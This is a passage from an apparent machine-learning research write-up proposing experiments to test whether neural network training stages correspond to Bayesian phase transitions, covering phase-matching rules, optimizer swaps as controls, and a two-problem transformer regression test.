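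### Deciding when two networks are in the same phase

Most of these designs need a rule for matching networks to phases. A workable rule is to compare predictions on a fixed set of inputs, including some from outside the training distribution. Two networks count as in the same phase if their predictions differ by no more than those of networks from different seeds at the same stage. Comparing weights fails because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Comparing loss alone also fails, as the two kinds of parenthesis classifier show.

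The choice of inputs matters because two stages may agree on most of them. According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, the influence between examples should peak most strongly for those on which two phases disagree, so influence measurements could be used to find the useful inputs. To avoid circularity, one would choose the inputs using one set of runs and do the matching on another.

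A checkpoint might also belong to no phase, although *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* and the work it builds on treat its neighbourhood as one. Running sampling chains without the usual pull towards the checkpoint would test this. If the chains drift away at every sample size, the posterior has no phase there, and the training stage can't be one side of a Bayesian transition.

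### Optimizer swaps and reversed tasks

Swapping the optimizer is a negative control because it leaves the posterior unchanged, apart from any effect of weight decay. Earlier experiments showed that the optimizer can change how long plateaus last, but it is still an open question whether it also changes the order of the stages in a large network. If two optimizers visit the same stages in different orders, at most one order can match that of the critical sample sizes.

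Converged networks should also agree across optimizers at each dataset size n. The copying experiment partly tests this. With softmax attention, every Adam run reached the solution the theory predicted, but with linear attention, some runs ended in local minima, and the researchers reported only those that reached the global minimum. The share of runs that ended in local minima at each n would have shown how far training can lag behind the posterior.

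Most tasks can't be used to distinguish the Bayesian order from the gradient order, because both processes tend to learn the strongest features first. The linear network with unequal input variances is an exception, since gradient descent learned mode A first while the posterior never favored A alone. A similar test could be run on a transformer trained on two unrelated regression problems at once. Problem A would have large inputs but little effect on the loss, and problem B would have small inputs and a large effect. As in the linear network, rescaling the inputs would change the gradient order but would affect the Bayesian order only through the prior.

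One would then compare a long run with networks trained to convergence on intermediate amounts of data. If the posterior governs the converged networks, they should have learned only B. If the long run learned A first, that would show that the clock claim fails in a transformer as well. If it learned B first despite B's weaker gradient, that would be unusually strong evidence for the claim. Running the experiment with both SGD and Adam would be worthwhile, since Adam partly cancels differences in gradient size and might learn the problems in a different order.

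This is one of the easiest of the five designs to run, and errors matter least for it. If the two problems are equally complex, the prediction depends only on which of two free energies is lower, and an experimenter can choose tasks that make the difference as large as necessary.
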